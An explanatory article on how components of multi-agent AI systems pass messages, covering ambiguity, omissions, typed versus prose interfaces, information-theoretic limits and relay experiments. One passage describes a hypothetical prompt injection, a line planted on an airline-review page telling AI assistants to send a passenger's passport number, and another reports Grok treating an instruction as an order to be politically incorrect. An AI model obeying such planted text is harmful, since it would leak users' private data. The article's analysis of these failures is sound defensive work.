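# Natural language as the interface between components of AI systems: ambiguity, failures and safety

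## How components of AI systems pass information to one another

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many products that people call "an AI" contain several such models, or several calls to the same model, joined by ordinary software. Engineers call a system like this modular because each part, or *component*, has its own input and output, and a developer can test or replace one component without rebuilding the others. A component may be a single call to a model, a tool such as a database or a calculator, or an agent, which is a model that the surrounding software allows to act over many steps. An *interface* is the point where one component's output becomes another's input, together with the rules on what may cross there. A *hand-off* is one transfer of a task or of information from one component to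 the next.

*AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* (Freestone, 2026), a paper for the Australian Army, gives the example of a traveller who asks for an economy flight to Melbourne next Wednesday, around 7. Suppose a travel-booking system receives this request. The *planner*, a model call, splits it into steps: search for flights, pick one, reserve it. The *worker*, another model call, carries out each step using a *tool*, the airline's booking program. The *checker*, a third model call, compares the reservation with the traveller's request and either approves it or sends it back. The airline's program accepts only requests in its own fixed layout. The other messages in the chain, from planner to worker and from worker to checker, are usually paragraphs of English.

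Larger systems are structured the same way. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company where one agent processes new employees, another sets up their computer accounts and a third adds them to the payroll. Each department automates its own work, but the agents still need information from one another.

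### Why the usual link is prose

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) reviewed toolkits for building multi-agent systems, including AutoGen, CAMEL and CrewAI, in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* and found that all of them use natural language by default. This is largely because developers train LLMs on enormous quantities of human writing, so one model's output is already the kind of input another handles well, and connecting the two takes no translation code. Earlier software had no comparable interface. Freestone recounts that from the 1960s programmers hoped to make programming languages so close to English that anyone could use them. They failed, less because of vocabulary than because a conventional program needs every condition spelled out, while people in conversation leave most conditions unsaid. An LLM, by contrast, accepts any string of characters and produces some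 output.

Engineers can also read a log of English messages without special software, and Zhou and colleagues credit natural-language communication with simpler interfaces and easier human supervision. Two teams don't need to agree on a format before their components exchange a first message. *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP* (Sarkar and Sarkar, 2025) lists natural-language channels among the advantages of multi-agent systems, which often work without hand-coded rules. In *Building Safer and Interoperable AI Systems* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Vinton Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, notes that LLMs can already interact with humans in text and speech and asks, "so why not with each other?"

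### One hand-off in four forms

On Monday 7 December 2026 the planner passes the search step to the worker. The message could take any of these forms:

| Form | The planner's message to the worker |
|---|---|
| Free text | Find an economy flight to Melbourne next Wednesday, some time around 7. |
| Structured message | `{"task": "find_flight", "to": "Melbourne", "when": "next Wednesday, some time around 7", "cabin": "economy"}` |
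| Typed values | `to = MEL, date = 2026-12-09, depart_after = 18:00, depart_before = 20:00, cabin = ECONOMY` |
| Latent channel | Several thousand decimal numbers from inside the planner: 0.118, −2.407, 0.033 and so on |

*Free text* is a natural-language message with no constraint on its form. It can contain reasons, exceptions and doubts, but also instructions that a third party has inserted.

A *structured message* follows a *schema*, a fixed list of named fields that the sender must fill. Developers often write it in JSON, a notation for labelled data that both people and programs can read. Software can reject a message that lacks a destination, but the schema does not rule out vague values. The "when" field above accepts any string, and the one it holds has at least four readings, since it could mean the morning or evening of either 9 or 16 December. The message therefore passes every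 automatic check while remaining as ambiguous as the original sentence. Zhou and colleagues similarly criticise current protocols for messages between agents, such as the Agent-to-Agent framework (A2A), for putting a structured wrapper around content that is still human language.

A *typed interface* goes further and accepts only values of declared kinds, such as a date, a whole number or a choice from a fixed list. The worker now has one date to work with, and the airport code rules out Melbourne in Florida, whose airport is MLB. But the planner had to choose 9 December over 16 December to fill the field, and if that choice was wrong, the worker receives the wrong date with no sign that it was in doubt. Freestone identifies a risk at this step, where an agent converting a loose request into fixed fields may lose the user's intent. Typed values also leave no place for some things the traveller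 might want to pass on, such as a remark that the train would do if the fare is too high.

A *latent channel* passes a model's internal numerical states, the long arrays of numbers it computes while processing text, instead of words. Zhou and colleagues argue that putting these states into words loses information, because different states can produce the same sentence and the receiver cannot work out which one did. Latent channels, which are still largely a subject of research, avoid that loss, but people cannot read them, and they work only if the numbers are compatible with the receiver's own internals.

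### Four ways a hand-off fails

People who complain about the prose that AI components pass to one another tend to call the problem "ambiguity". They use the word for four different faults, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

*Ambiguity* proper means that a message has more than one reasonable reading and the receiver may choose the wrong one. Reid and colleagues give the example of the instruction "set the counter". The receiving agent may set a different counter from the one the sender meant, or set the right counter to the wrong value. They add that an LLM agent, unlike a person, may invent the missing details. In their longer example, set during a power cut, an agent that manages the electricity grid tells an agent that writes public announcements that a substation is now "stable". To a grid engineer, this means that the substation is no longer about to fail but is still fragile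 and cannot carry a full load, while in public relations it means that the problem is over. The second agent announces that residents may use power as normal, demand surges, and the substation fails again. This example is more troubling than the first because the message looks complete, so neither agent has a reason to query it. Both examples are invented and don't show how often such failures happen.

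The example of the counter also contains an *omission*. The receiver can try to interpret which counter the sender means, but it cannot work out the value, because the message does not include it. Clear messages can have omissions too. If the planner passes on the date, time and cabin but leaves out that the traveller needs a wheelchair, the booking will be wrong even though every word the worker receives has only one meaning. Reid and colleagues describe a retailer whose ordering agent buys a large stock of games consoles at the current price while its pricing agent raises the price by 250% without telling the ordering agent, so customers leave just as the stock arrives.

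In other cases the message is complete and clear, but the receiver misuses it. According to Reid and colleagues, LLM agents may ignore one another, lose track of what an earlier message contained, or turn a negative constraint into a directive. As an example of the last, they cite xAI's standing instruction to its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Grok appeared to treat this as an order to be politically incorrect. The sender here was a company, not another component, and one could argue that the wording made the misreading likely, although it did include the condition about substantiation.

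The remaining fault is that a message carries instructions it should not. Suppose the worker reads a web page of airline reviews where someone has planted a line telling AI assistants to send the passenger's passport number to a certain address. If a model treats that line as an order, the attack is a *prompt injection*. The line itself is clear and complete. Freestone traces the weakness to the lack of a boundary between instructions and data. Programming languages separate the two sharply, but an LLM receives both as one stream of text.

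Typed values prevent some of these faults but not others. A date field gives the worker only one way to read the date, a compulsory field stops the planner from leaving it out, and a field that accepts only airport codes excludes a planted sentence. No format prevents a worker that has received 9 December from booking the 10th, although ordinary software can easily compare the two dates afterwards. A format also doesn't help when the content is false from the start. In another scenario from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K", and the agents for purchasing, production and shipping all act on the larger number. An interface that accepts whole numbers would not catch this error, because 10,500 and 105,000 are both valid entries.

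Small faults can also build up over a series of hand-offs. In a *relay*, each component receives only the previous message and rewrites it for the next. The *fidelity* of a message is the share of the original facts that a reader can recover from it. One precaution is *re-grounding*, which means giving a later component the original source along with the message. The travel system does this when it gives the checker both the traveller's request and the worker's report.

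### Earlier languages for agents

Engineers tried to solve some of these problems decades before LLMs. They drew on the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who had argued that to utter a sentence is to perform an act, such as asking, promising or ordering. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), from an American research project of the early 1990s, required every message to carry a label for its act, called the *performative*. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) gives the examples of `tell`, which a sender uses to change the receiver's beliefs, and `achieve`, which it uses to change the receiver's goals. The English sentence "the seat should be by the window" could be a report about a booking or an order to change it, but a KQML sender has to show which it means by choosing `tell` or `achieve`.

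The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, followed with its own Agent Communication Language (FIPA-ACL), which kept the performatives and defined each of them in formal logic. To send an `inform` message, for example, the sender must believe the proposition and must not suppose that the receiver already has a view on it. The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe it. Both languages fixed the type of act, but neither prescribes a language for the content, according to *A Multi-agent Based Digital Preservation Model* (2014). Many KQML users wrote their content in a logical notation, but the standard itself would have allowed an ambiguous sentence, just as the JSON message does.

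The two languages did well among specialists. *Augmenting Agent Platforms to Facilitate Conversation Reasoning* (2015) counts support for one or the other as a core feature of many agent toolkits. They did not spread much further, partly because KQML existed in several versions with different sets of performatives. An agent did not have to support every performative, so two programs that both used KQML might have few message types in common. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) cites the computer scientist Munindar Singh's judgment that the attempt to standardise on KQML failed. The formal definitions were also a problem because they refer to beliefs, and one company's program cannot inspect the beliefs of another company's program.

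*Coral Protocol* (2025), a proposal for new agent infrastructure, observes that when LLMs revived interest in agents, developers mostly passed over the old standards in favour of lightweight JSON or natural language. LLMs were able to use the old standards. In an experiment for *Beyond Natural Language* (2024), two agents running on GPT-4 successfully exchanged messages in KQML, one of those standards, although formats that the models chose took fewer tokens (the word fragments in which an LLM processes text).

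### The objection to prose and the reply

Freestone's objection starts from a definition of communication as a sender's attempt to control a receiver's behaviour without direct force. Languages then differ in how complex their commands can be, how ambiguous they are, and how much context a receiver needs to follow them. Programming languages allow complex commands with almost no ambiguity and no need for outside context, because people designed them for fully cooperative machines. Natural language (NL) evolved among people who were partly allies and partly rivals, and who could usually see what the speaker was pointing at, so it permits deception and leaves much of the meaning to context. Freestone cites the charge of the Light Brigade and the Battle of Gettysburg, where commanders' vague orders led to disaster. Armed forces have since tried to make English more reliable with phonetic alphabets,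 standard layouts for orders and compulsory readback. Freestone argues that better AI will not remove the problem, because "while the models will improve, the medium (NL) will not", and advises the Australian Army to prohibit agent-to-agent communication because malicious prompts could spread between agents and ambiguity could cascade.

Cerf's worry is milder. He writes that people misunderstand each other all the time, sometimes seriously and sometimes only in small ways, such as bringing a flyswatter to someone who wanted a glass of water. He does not object to text itself, and in an earlier column for *Communications of the ACM* he thought that a text-based protocol between AI systems might be adequate and easier for people to debug. But he would like agents to have a controlled vocabulary with agreed meanings and a way to confirm intent. He was still making this case in June 2026, when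 he told a conference that natural language alone would not be enough for coordination between machines, according to CircleID's *Vinton Cerf Retires After Two Decades at Google* (2026).

Neither writer offers measurements, and Cerf, who disclaims any expertise in AI, calls his view a conjecture. Freestone's argument from the long history of human deception also applies poorly to components. The planner and the worker in one company's system are not rivals, so that history matters mainly where outside text enters the system. The point about context still holds, but the contrast with programming languages is slightly overstated, because the meaning of code can also depend on context. In Python, a plus sign adds two numbers but joins two strings. This causes no confusion because a fixed rule determines which meaning applies, whereas English has no such rule for "next Wednesday".

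How much this ambiguity matters depends partly on the receiver. A more capable model with the traveller's calendar in its input will pick the right Wednesday more often, even though the medium is still natural language. If nothing in the input settles the date, a more capable model does better only if it asks. Freestone recommends a similar practice, known in the military as back briefing, in which the receiver restates the order in its own words before acting on it.

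Defenders of natural language reply that its looseness makes it useful. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a comparison of older agent systems with LLM-based ones, acknowledges that formal languages are reliable but says that natural language can convey nuance and context that they cannot encode. This might matter at the company with separate agents for personnel and payroll. Suppose a new employee starts on Monday, but on half pay until a visa comes through. If the schema between the two agents has only one field for the start date and one for the salary, the sender must leave out the condition, so a format designed to prevent ambiguity causes an omission. A sentence would have included the condition, even if the receiving agent's developers had never thought of such a case.

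Freestone accepts that rigid schemas give up the flexibility and accessibility that led people to adopt LLMs, and that they may not be worth the effort for some applications. Some designers try to combine prose with structured formats. Agora, for example, is a protocol that lets components start in prose and switch to an agreed format for frequent exchanges.

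## What theory says a message can lose

Freestone and Cerf criticise prose without measuring what it loses. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, offers a way to define the loss. The definition starts from the *data processing inequality*, the rule that processing a message cannot add information about its source that the message lacks. If the planner in the travel-booking system leaves the wheelchair out of its message, the worker and any later components can only guess at it, however much they reason about the message or rewrite it.

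### A message and its source

The formal version uses two quantities. The *entropy* of an unknown, H(Y), is the amount of uncertainty about it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, which equals log 2, or about 0.69, in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The *mutual information* I(Y; M) is the average amount by which knowing M reduces the uncertainty about Y. Let Y be the right answer to a task, C everything the sender has in its input, and M the message that it writes from C. Then:

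I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, prove the matching result for error rates. The lowest error rate achievable from C is never higher than the lowest achievable from M. This is because a model that holds C could write M itself, apply whatever rule the receiver uses to turn M into an answer, and be right just as often. It might also have a better rule that uses details missing from M.

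The two sides are equal when the message M keeps everything in C that bears on the answer. The proof holds for a message in any form, including an English paragraph, a JSON record or an array of decimals.

The comparison assumes that a model holding C uses it perfectly, but real models use long inputs less well than short ones. Tran and Kiela tested single models against teams of agents on questions that require several facts, giving both sides the same budget of reasoning tokens. The single model matched or beat the teams at every budget except the smallest. When they corrupted its input heavily enough, the teams outperformed it.

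*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares a single agent, whose error rate rises as its input grows, with a chain of fresh agents, which loses something at each hand-off. In the paper's illustration, an agent that reconciles a ledger fails on about 1% of transactions when it starts fresh, 5% by the 22nd and 19% by the hundredth. Anchan and Sen then measured both effects for one model on a real ledger task and calculated that handing over to a fresh agent every five steps would start to beat a single agent at a length of ten steps. The chain did win at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they ran no other lengths, so the ten-step threshold was not tested. A hand-off that loses information can therefore still be worth making. *PACE* (2026) lists further cases where the inequality does not count against a team, such as tasks that need several external tools at once.

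### Accurate reports that settle nothing

The inequality compares a message with its source but does not specify what the message should contain. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) sets three requirements for communication in teams where each agent holds a different part of the evidence. *Sufficiency* means that the format can carry what the joint decision needs, *selection* means that the sender picks out the relevant evidence, and *utilization* means that the receiver uses it correctly. If sufficiency or selection fails, the message omits needed evidence, whereas a failure of utilization means that the receiver misuses a complete message.

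In their simplest example, a customer orders a connector. There are two equally likely types, and the type delivered is independent of the type ordered. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If they tell each other the types, they can tell whether the order is right. If each agent instead sends only its estimate of the probability that the types match, both correctly report 50%, whichever type they saw, and they still can't tell whether the order is right.

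Chu and Shen call the shortfall the *reporting loss*. Let U be the agents' private evidence, S the information they share and P their reports:

reporting loss = I(Y; U | S, P)

This is the information about the outcome that remains in the private evidence once the reports are known. It also equals the increase in the best achievable *log loss*, a score that penalises a forecaster for giving a low probability to what happened. In the connector example, the reports leave an uncertainty of log 2 nats and the evidence leaves none, so the loss is log 2 nats, or one bit, which is all the information there was about the outcome.

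Probability reports work well in other tasks. They are sufficient when each agent's evidence is independent of the others' once the true state is fixed. Chu and Shen's monitoring task has three agents, each with an instrument that is right 70% of the time, and an inspection result that all three can see. The correct method multiplies the agents' odds and divides out the two extra copies of the shared evidence. If the inspection is right 75% of the time, and it and all three instruments indicate a fault, each agent's odds of a fault are 7 to 1. The combined odds are 7³ ÷ 3², or about 38 to 1; without the division they would be 343 to 1. With the division, the reports of two Qwen models gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings.

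In a harder version of the connector task, the product also had to meet requirements for capacity and temperature. Pooled probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a reader that received the specifications got all 60 right. The Qwen models had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so the errors came from sending probabilities instead of specifications. In a separate series of nine settings, Chu and Shen measured a penalty for the larger Qwen model that was within 0.020 nats of the theoretical loss. The smaller model's penalty differed more from the theoretical loss because that model made mistakes of its own.

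The messages that lost information here were numbers between 0 and 1, so prose did not cause the loss. A typed interface would accept such numbers, and a stricter type would not have prevented the loss. The messages that succeeded were also structured, as labelled values such as `E017=1`.

Selecting what to send is hard when the sender does not know what the receiver will need. In the lookup task, one agent holds a manual that marks each of 16 or 64 error codes as needing service or not, and another agent knows which code has come up. If the agent with the manual has to speak first, its message must cover every code, so the length grows in proportion to the manual. If the other agent names the code first, the exchange for a 64-code manual takes only six bits for the question and one for the reply.

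With a limit of 64 tokens, asking first produced the right answer in all 100 cases for both Qwen models. A one-shot message had room for seven table entries, which included the right one in 29 cases. The reader had to guess in the other 71, and got 74 of the 100 right overall. Much of that gap came from the labelled format. When Chu and Shen packed the table into hexadecimal digits, the whole table fitted within the limit, and one-shot messages did as well as asking first on the 50 cases tested.

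Models also do not reliably ask for the information they need. Gemma, a small model from Google, omitted the code from 32 of 50 exchanges and answered 35 correctly, compared with 37 using a one-shot message. It answered correctly in all 16 exchanges where both the code and the matching entry reached the reader.

Poor rules for dividing a token limit between agents can also cause omissions. In one version of the connector task, agents took turns within the 64-token limit. The software allowed the first speaker 21 tokens and advised it to send at most two facts, although its three relevant facts would have fit in 19 tokens. The order's temperature requirement was missing from 40 of the larger model's 60 exchanges. That model made seven errors, all in cases where a needed fact was missing, and it answered all seven correctly when given every fact.

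Utilization can fail even when the message contains all the information needed. A packed table of 1,024 codes fits into 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. When Chu and Shen reran the same prompts with the reasoning allowance raised from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it found all 25. Asking first also got all 25 with far fewer message tokens, but it took about eight times as much total computation as the original one-shot run.

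### What more reasoning can repair

More reasoning fixed the errors in the table of 1,024 codes, but it could not have fixed the pooled probabilities. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, which they revised in October, write the difference as a sum. Let H be the information that reaches the component making the final decision. Its risk, meaning its expected loss, is:

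risk = V(H) + e(H)

V(H) is the risk an ideal reasoner would still face with only H to go on. The other term, e(H), is the extra risk from the actual component not being ideal. A better model or longer reasoning can reduce e(H), at best to zero. Lowering V(H) requires new information, for example from another look at the source.

In a relay, V can only stay the same or rise from one message to the next. If the score is log loss, the increase at each step equals the information about the answer that was in the previous message but is missing from the new one, and the total information lost is the sum of these increases. A step that preserves all the relevant information adds zero, so the number of steps alone does not determine the total.

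Ao and colleagues also show that the value of a report depends on what the other agents report. Suppose two agents each hold one of 100 labels, from 00 to 99. A coordinator must find out whether the labels match and, if so, which label they share. Each agent may send one digit. The coordinator can then make checks, each time asking one agent about one label, such as "is yours 37?"

If both agents report the tens digit and both send 3, the shared label could be any of the ten from 30 to 39. Each failed check rules out only one label, so the coordinator may need 10 checks. If one agent reports the tens digit, 3, and the other reports the units digit, 7, the only label they could share is 37, and the coordinator can find out whether they do with two checks, one with each agent.

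Each digit carries about 3.3 bits in both arrangements, so measuring each message separately would not reveal the difference. If the coordinator can make only two checks, matching reports let it identify at most three in ten shared labels, while crossed reports let it identify all of them. A schema that asks both agents for the same field would impose the worse arrangement, however precisely it defined the field.

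The best summary also depends on whether the receiver can go back to the source. In another of their results, a source holds several yes-or-no facts and one location, and the message has room for the facts or the location but not both. Suppose there are three facts, which have eight possible combinations, and eight possible locations. If each fact is more likely to be needed than the location, and the receiver cannot look again, the message should carry the facts. If the receiver can look again, finding a location the message left out could take seven checks, while finding any one omitted fact would take only one.

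Ao and colleagues ran a small test in which LLM agents reviewed plans for assigning services. Reviewers that saw only the reports were right in five of eight cases, while those that could request the original records were right in all eight. Eight cases are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, but its direction matches what the formula predicts when the reports leave out something the decision needs.

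### Whether prose must lose something

In June 2025 Zhou and colleagues made a stronger claim, that agents communicating in natural language always lose some information and that better prompts or added memory cannot prevent it. They reason that different internal states can produce the same sentence, so a receiver's reconstruction of the sender's state will almost always be wrong. They measure the loss as the squared distance between the true and reconstructed states, summed over all the steps of a conversation, and assert that this total has a lower bound above zero.

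They give no proof, but one is easy to supply under three assumptions:

- There are more possible states than possible messages, so at least two states that actually occur must share a message.
- The receiver has nothing except the message to go on.
- Loss means distance from the sender's internal numbers.

A receiver that gets the shared message cannot reconstruct both states, so its average error stays above zero.

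The first assumption is realistic, at least for short messages. *Beyond tokens* (2026) calculates that one token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits, thousands of times less than the internal state that produces it. That limit applies to each token, so a message of 200 tokens could carry around 3,000 bits. An airport, a date, a time and a cabin class together need only a few dozen bits.

The second assumption fails if the sender forwards its source. A model computes its state from the text in front of it, including whatever it has written so far, so a receiver that runs the same model can repeat the computation from the same text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different input texts lead to different states, so the state also determines the text. They ran billions of tests on six models and never found two inputs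 with the same state. The proof treats the numbers inside a model as exact, but computers round them, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out. Still, the input was already in words, so it can be sent without loss. Information is lost when the planner sends a summary of its input instead of the input itself, or when the receiver is a different model.

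The third assumption matters most. The worker needs to find the right flight, which it can do without reproducing the planner's internal numbers. In Ao and colleagues' framework, a message loses nothing if an ideal receiver would assign the same probabilities to the possible answers after reading it as after seeing the source. "The customer ordered type A" meets that standard in the connector example, although it conveys almost nothing about the state of the model that wrote it.

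The bound also applies to typed messages. A record with an airport, a date, two times and a cabin class has far fewer possible values than a paragraph, so more of the sender's internal states must map to each value. By Zhou and colleagues' measure, the typed record is therefore worse than the prose. They allow exceptions for "structural priors or invertible semantic interfaces", but a schema does not make the sender's state recoverable. A latent channel might, if it passed the complete state to an identical model. If loss instead means a worse decision, either prose or typed values can reduce it to zero.

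An earlier version of Ao and colleagues' paper, from March 2026, includes a rule for comparing formats. One message is at least as good as another if someone who has it could produce a substitute for the other without consulting the source. By this rule, a structured message is sometimes at least as good as prose, but prose can also be better. A reader could fill in the payroll schema from a sentence about the new employee on half pay, but could not recover the visa condition from the completed schema.

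The March version also reports an experiment in which a chain of three agents answered multiple-choice questions, and only the first agent saw the question. Accuracy was 75.2% when the agents passed on a probability for each option and 58.1% when they passed on prose. Probabilities suited this task, unlike the connector task, because the final agent only had to pick the most likely option. The comparison was also uneven, because the first agent in the prose chain was told to analyse the question without answering it, while the first agent in the other chain had to estimate how likely each answer was.

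### Situations that look the same

Sometimes the information is missing before the first hand-off. The planner cannot fill in a date field correctly if the traveller's request does not make clear which Wednesday. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives an exact condition for acting safely in such cases. Two situations are *aliased* if they look identical to the decider. The decider can always act correctly only if, for each view it might have, at least one action is acceptable in every situation consistent with that view.

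The request for a flight "next Wednesday, around 7" has four readings, and each calls for a different booking. A system with only that sentence cannot tell the readings apart. If it picks one at random, it has a one-in-four chance of booking the right flight, whichever one the traveller meant, and no other method can guarantee better odds. One yes-or-no answer, such as whether the traveller means the evening, raises the guarantee to one in two, and a second answer identifies the right flight. The system can also look for an action that suits all four readings, such as holding a seat on each flight while it asks.

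This is a worst-case limit. If most people who use the phrase mean the evening of the nearer Wednesday, a system that assumes so will be right more often than one time in four, but it will be wrong for everyone who means something else.

Extra agents do not help if they only talk among themselves. Heng proves that their conversation depends only on the information they collectively had at the start, so a critic and a second checker that read the same sentence as the planner have no more information than it does. A tool can help because it adds new information, such as the traveller's calendar.

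Heng tested the idea on a log in which three teams make, undo and reapply changes to a shared setting. A model had to name the setting's current version. It was right in all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. When that event was hidden, three different histories produced the same log, so a guess had a one in three chance of being right. With longer reasoning, reviewers or majority votes, the model gave between 12 and 17 correct answers, and none of these scores was significantly better than chance. Adding one sentence that stated the missing event brought the score back to 40. A stricter format for the rest of the log would have made no difference.

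### What is peculiar to prose

The limits so far apply to any message short enough to leave something out. They depend on what the sender knows, what it includes and whether the receiver can go back to the source. Ambiguity is a limit more specific to prose: the sender knows the answer and tries to include it, but the wording allows another reading.

Ambiguity is partly a by-product of efficiency. *Ambiguity in language networks* (2014) reviews an argument that a language only needs to convey what the context has not already supplied. Repeating the context would make a sentence clearer in isolation but longer than necessary, so efficient language looks ambiguous to anyone without the context. "Around 7" is clear to two people who have been discussing evening flights. If the planner has read that discussion but the worker receives only the final sentence, the hand-off has created an ambiguity.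 Sending the discussion as well would remove it without changing the format.

Agents that share the same facts can still disagree if they interpret those facts differently. Halpern and Kets (2012) model such agents in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs*. The economist Robert Aumann had proved that people who start from the same beliefs and openly know each other's current opinions cannot continue to disagree. Halpern and Kets prove that this no longer holds if the information is ambiguous. In Reid and colleagues' power-cut scenario, the grid agent and the public-relations agent could have identical records and still disagree about whether the substation was safe, because they interpret "stable" differently.

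A typed interface would not necessarily prevent that. The field `stable = true` is a valid boolean but leaves both readings open. The grid agent would have to send something whose meaning both sides had agreed on in advance, such as the load in megawatts that the substation can carry. Prose could also state that figure, but a schema can require the sender to supply it every time.

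## Experiments that pass the same facts along a chain

Theory shows that a relay cannot restore a fact once a message has dropped it, but it does not show how many facts real models drop. Researchers measure this with versions of the children's game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next. In most of these experiments every message is prose, so a loss could come from the format, the model or the instructions. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) varied the format but kept the facts, instructions and scoring the same, so it is the most direct test of whether prose itself loses information in a relay.

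### Five formats over six hops

Zeng's software wrote short work briefs, each containing twelve invented facts about a software migration, a technical incident or a delivery. A migration brief, for example, names the person who owns the job and the person who reviews it, and gives a deadline, a budget and a rule about what must move first. The first model in the chain rewrote the whole brief in one of five formats. Each later model saw only the previous message and reissued it in the same format. Zeng calls each rewriting a hop, and every chain had six. The formats were:

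- free prose, with no constraints;
- prose with a precision instruction, which told the model to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes exactly as they were;
- JSON with six fixed fields, for the title, people, quantities, constraints, dependencies and prohibitions;
- triples, which are lines made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "job, owner, Felix Okafor";
- key-value lines such as `job_owner: Felix Okafor`, with no fixed list of keys.

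None of these is a typed interface. The software checked that the JSON was valid, but not what kind of value each field held.

To measure fidelity, Zeng had a strong model answer twelve questions about each message without seeing the original brief. A program then compared the answers with the facts it had used to build the brief. The same model graded every chain, so a weak relay's poor score could not be due to a weak grader. Zeng also counted the facts whose exact wording was still in the message, a cruder check that needed no grader.

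### A strong relay and a weak one

DeepSeek-v4-flash, a strong commercial model, relayed 100 briefs in each format, and in every format at least 97.3% of the facts were still recoverable after six hops. Prose with the precision instruction kept all of them, and JSON kept 99.8%. Key-value lines did worst, losing 2.7 points at the first hop and almost nothing afterwards. Only free prose kept losing facts from hop to hop, and that loss came to 0.4 points over the whole chain.

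The precision instruction also produced shorter messages than the schema, averaging 143 tokens against 194 for JSON, and DeepSeek used about four times as many hidden reasoning tokens to produce the JSON. A partial repeat with a second strong model, mimo-v2.5-pro, gave similar results on the exact-wording count. Free prose fell from 96.4% to 95.1%, while JSON and precise prose stayed above 99%.

Real components usually process a message before passing it on. In another run, Zeng asked DeepSeek to explain at every hop which item was most urgent, and the software deleted this analysis before forwarding the rest. The analysis increased the number of tokens by 24% to 53%, but any effect on fidelity was within 1.8 points.

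The format mattered much more with a weak relay. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a 1.5-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a home computer. On 50 briefs, its fidelity after six hops ranged from 81.7% for precise prose to 61.2% for triples, a spread of 20.5 points. DeepSeek's spread on the same briefs was 2.3 points.

Qwen lost many facts when it first converted the brief into a rigid format. After one hop, JSON stood at 80.0% and key-value lines at 76.5%, compared with 96.2% for precise prose. Over the remaining five hops, however, JSON lost only 4.7 points, while precise prose lost 14.5 and free prose 21.8. JSON therefore rose from fourth place after the first hop to second after the last. Only about 1% of the JSON messages were invalid, so the small model was losing facts even though it followed the format.

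Key-value lines started even lower than JSON and still lost 14.2 points, which counts against the idea that JSON lost little later on only because its fragile facts had already gone. Zeng also found that, of the facts that were correct after the first hop, 94% were still correct after the sixth in JSON, compared with 74% to 85% in the other formats.

Zeng's explanation is that a fixed set of fields gives each fact its own place, from which the next model can copy it. Triples and key-value lines, which have structure but no fixed set of fields, drifted about as much as prose. The explanation is plausible, but Zeng tested only one fixed schema, and part of the reason could be that models see a great deal of JSON in training.

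After six hops, precise prose was still 6.3 points ahead of JSON, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 points behind to 13.0 ahead. If each format kept losing facts at its own rate, JSON would take the lead at about the ninth or tenth hop, but Zeng ran no chain that long. Zeng also suggests that a strong model could convert the brief into JSON for weak models to pass along. That would avoid the heavy loss of facts at the first step, but nobody has tested it in this setup.

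All these losses are omissions or copying errors. A port number or a reviewer's name has only one reasonable reading, so the experiment does not measure how often a receiver picks the wrong reading of an ambiguous message.

### A wrong name planted midway

Zeng then tested whether structure helps a chain recover from a mistake. In chains run by the weak model, the software paused after the third hop and replaced the owner's name with another plausible one, for instance "Hassan Petrov" for "Felix Okafor". It continued each chain twice, once from the altered message and once from the unaltered one, so that any difference between the two had to come from the false name. This required the right name to still be present after the third hop, as it was in 164 of 200 chains.

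Three hops later, the wrong name remained in 83% of the key-value chains, 97% of the JSON chains and all of the precise prose chains. The true name survived about as often in the unaltered copies, between 86% and 100%. A format that preserves correct facts well therefore preserves false ones too. Zeng contrasts this with an error-correcting code, which, unlike an ordinary schema, adds redundant symbols to a message so that a receiver can detect and repair damage.

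The false name caused no detectable loss among the other eleven facts in any format, but the estimates are imprecise enough to allow a loss of up to 13 points in free prose and 10 in key-value lines. An owner's name is also an easy case, because no other fact in the brief depends on it. Zeng's relays only copied, so the test cannot show how an error spreads through components that calculate with what they receive, as in Reid and colleagues' example of the misread bar chart. The briefs also contained no contradiction that a format might have exposed, such as three costs and a total that did not match.

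The study's design also favours high fidelity, because the briefs are dense, regular and in English, and Zeng told every model to reissue the complete brief. It compares only one strong model with one weak model, and they differ in maker and numerical precision as well as size. DeepSeek was both the strong relay and the grader, although the exact-wording count, which involves no grader, showed the same broad pattern.

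### Translation and paraphrase

Earlier experiments had found far heavier losses. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, but larger than Zeng's weak relay. One chain through Thai started with a news story about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. By the tenth round, the story had changed so that a bus was fined. By the hundredth, a small car was receiving compensation after a collision with a rock, and the story also included an explosion.

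The models had to change the language of the text, and the prompt told them to preserve all of the original meaning. A judge model scored the results by checking each claim in the new version against the original. Unlike with Zeng's measure, a text that leaves facts out can still score well if its remaining claims match the original.

Scores fell fastest when two models took turns and each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German. After ten rounds, only 5.4% of the claims still matched the source, but each round contains five translations, so the text had been translated fifty times. On news articles, the Llama model lost accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that models handle a language worse when they have seen less of it in training.

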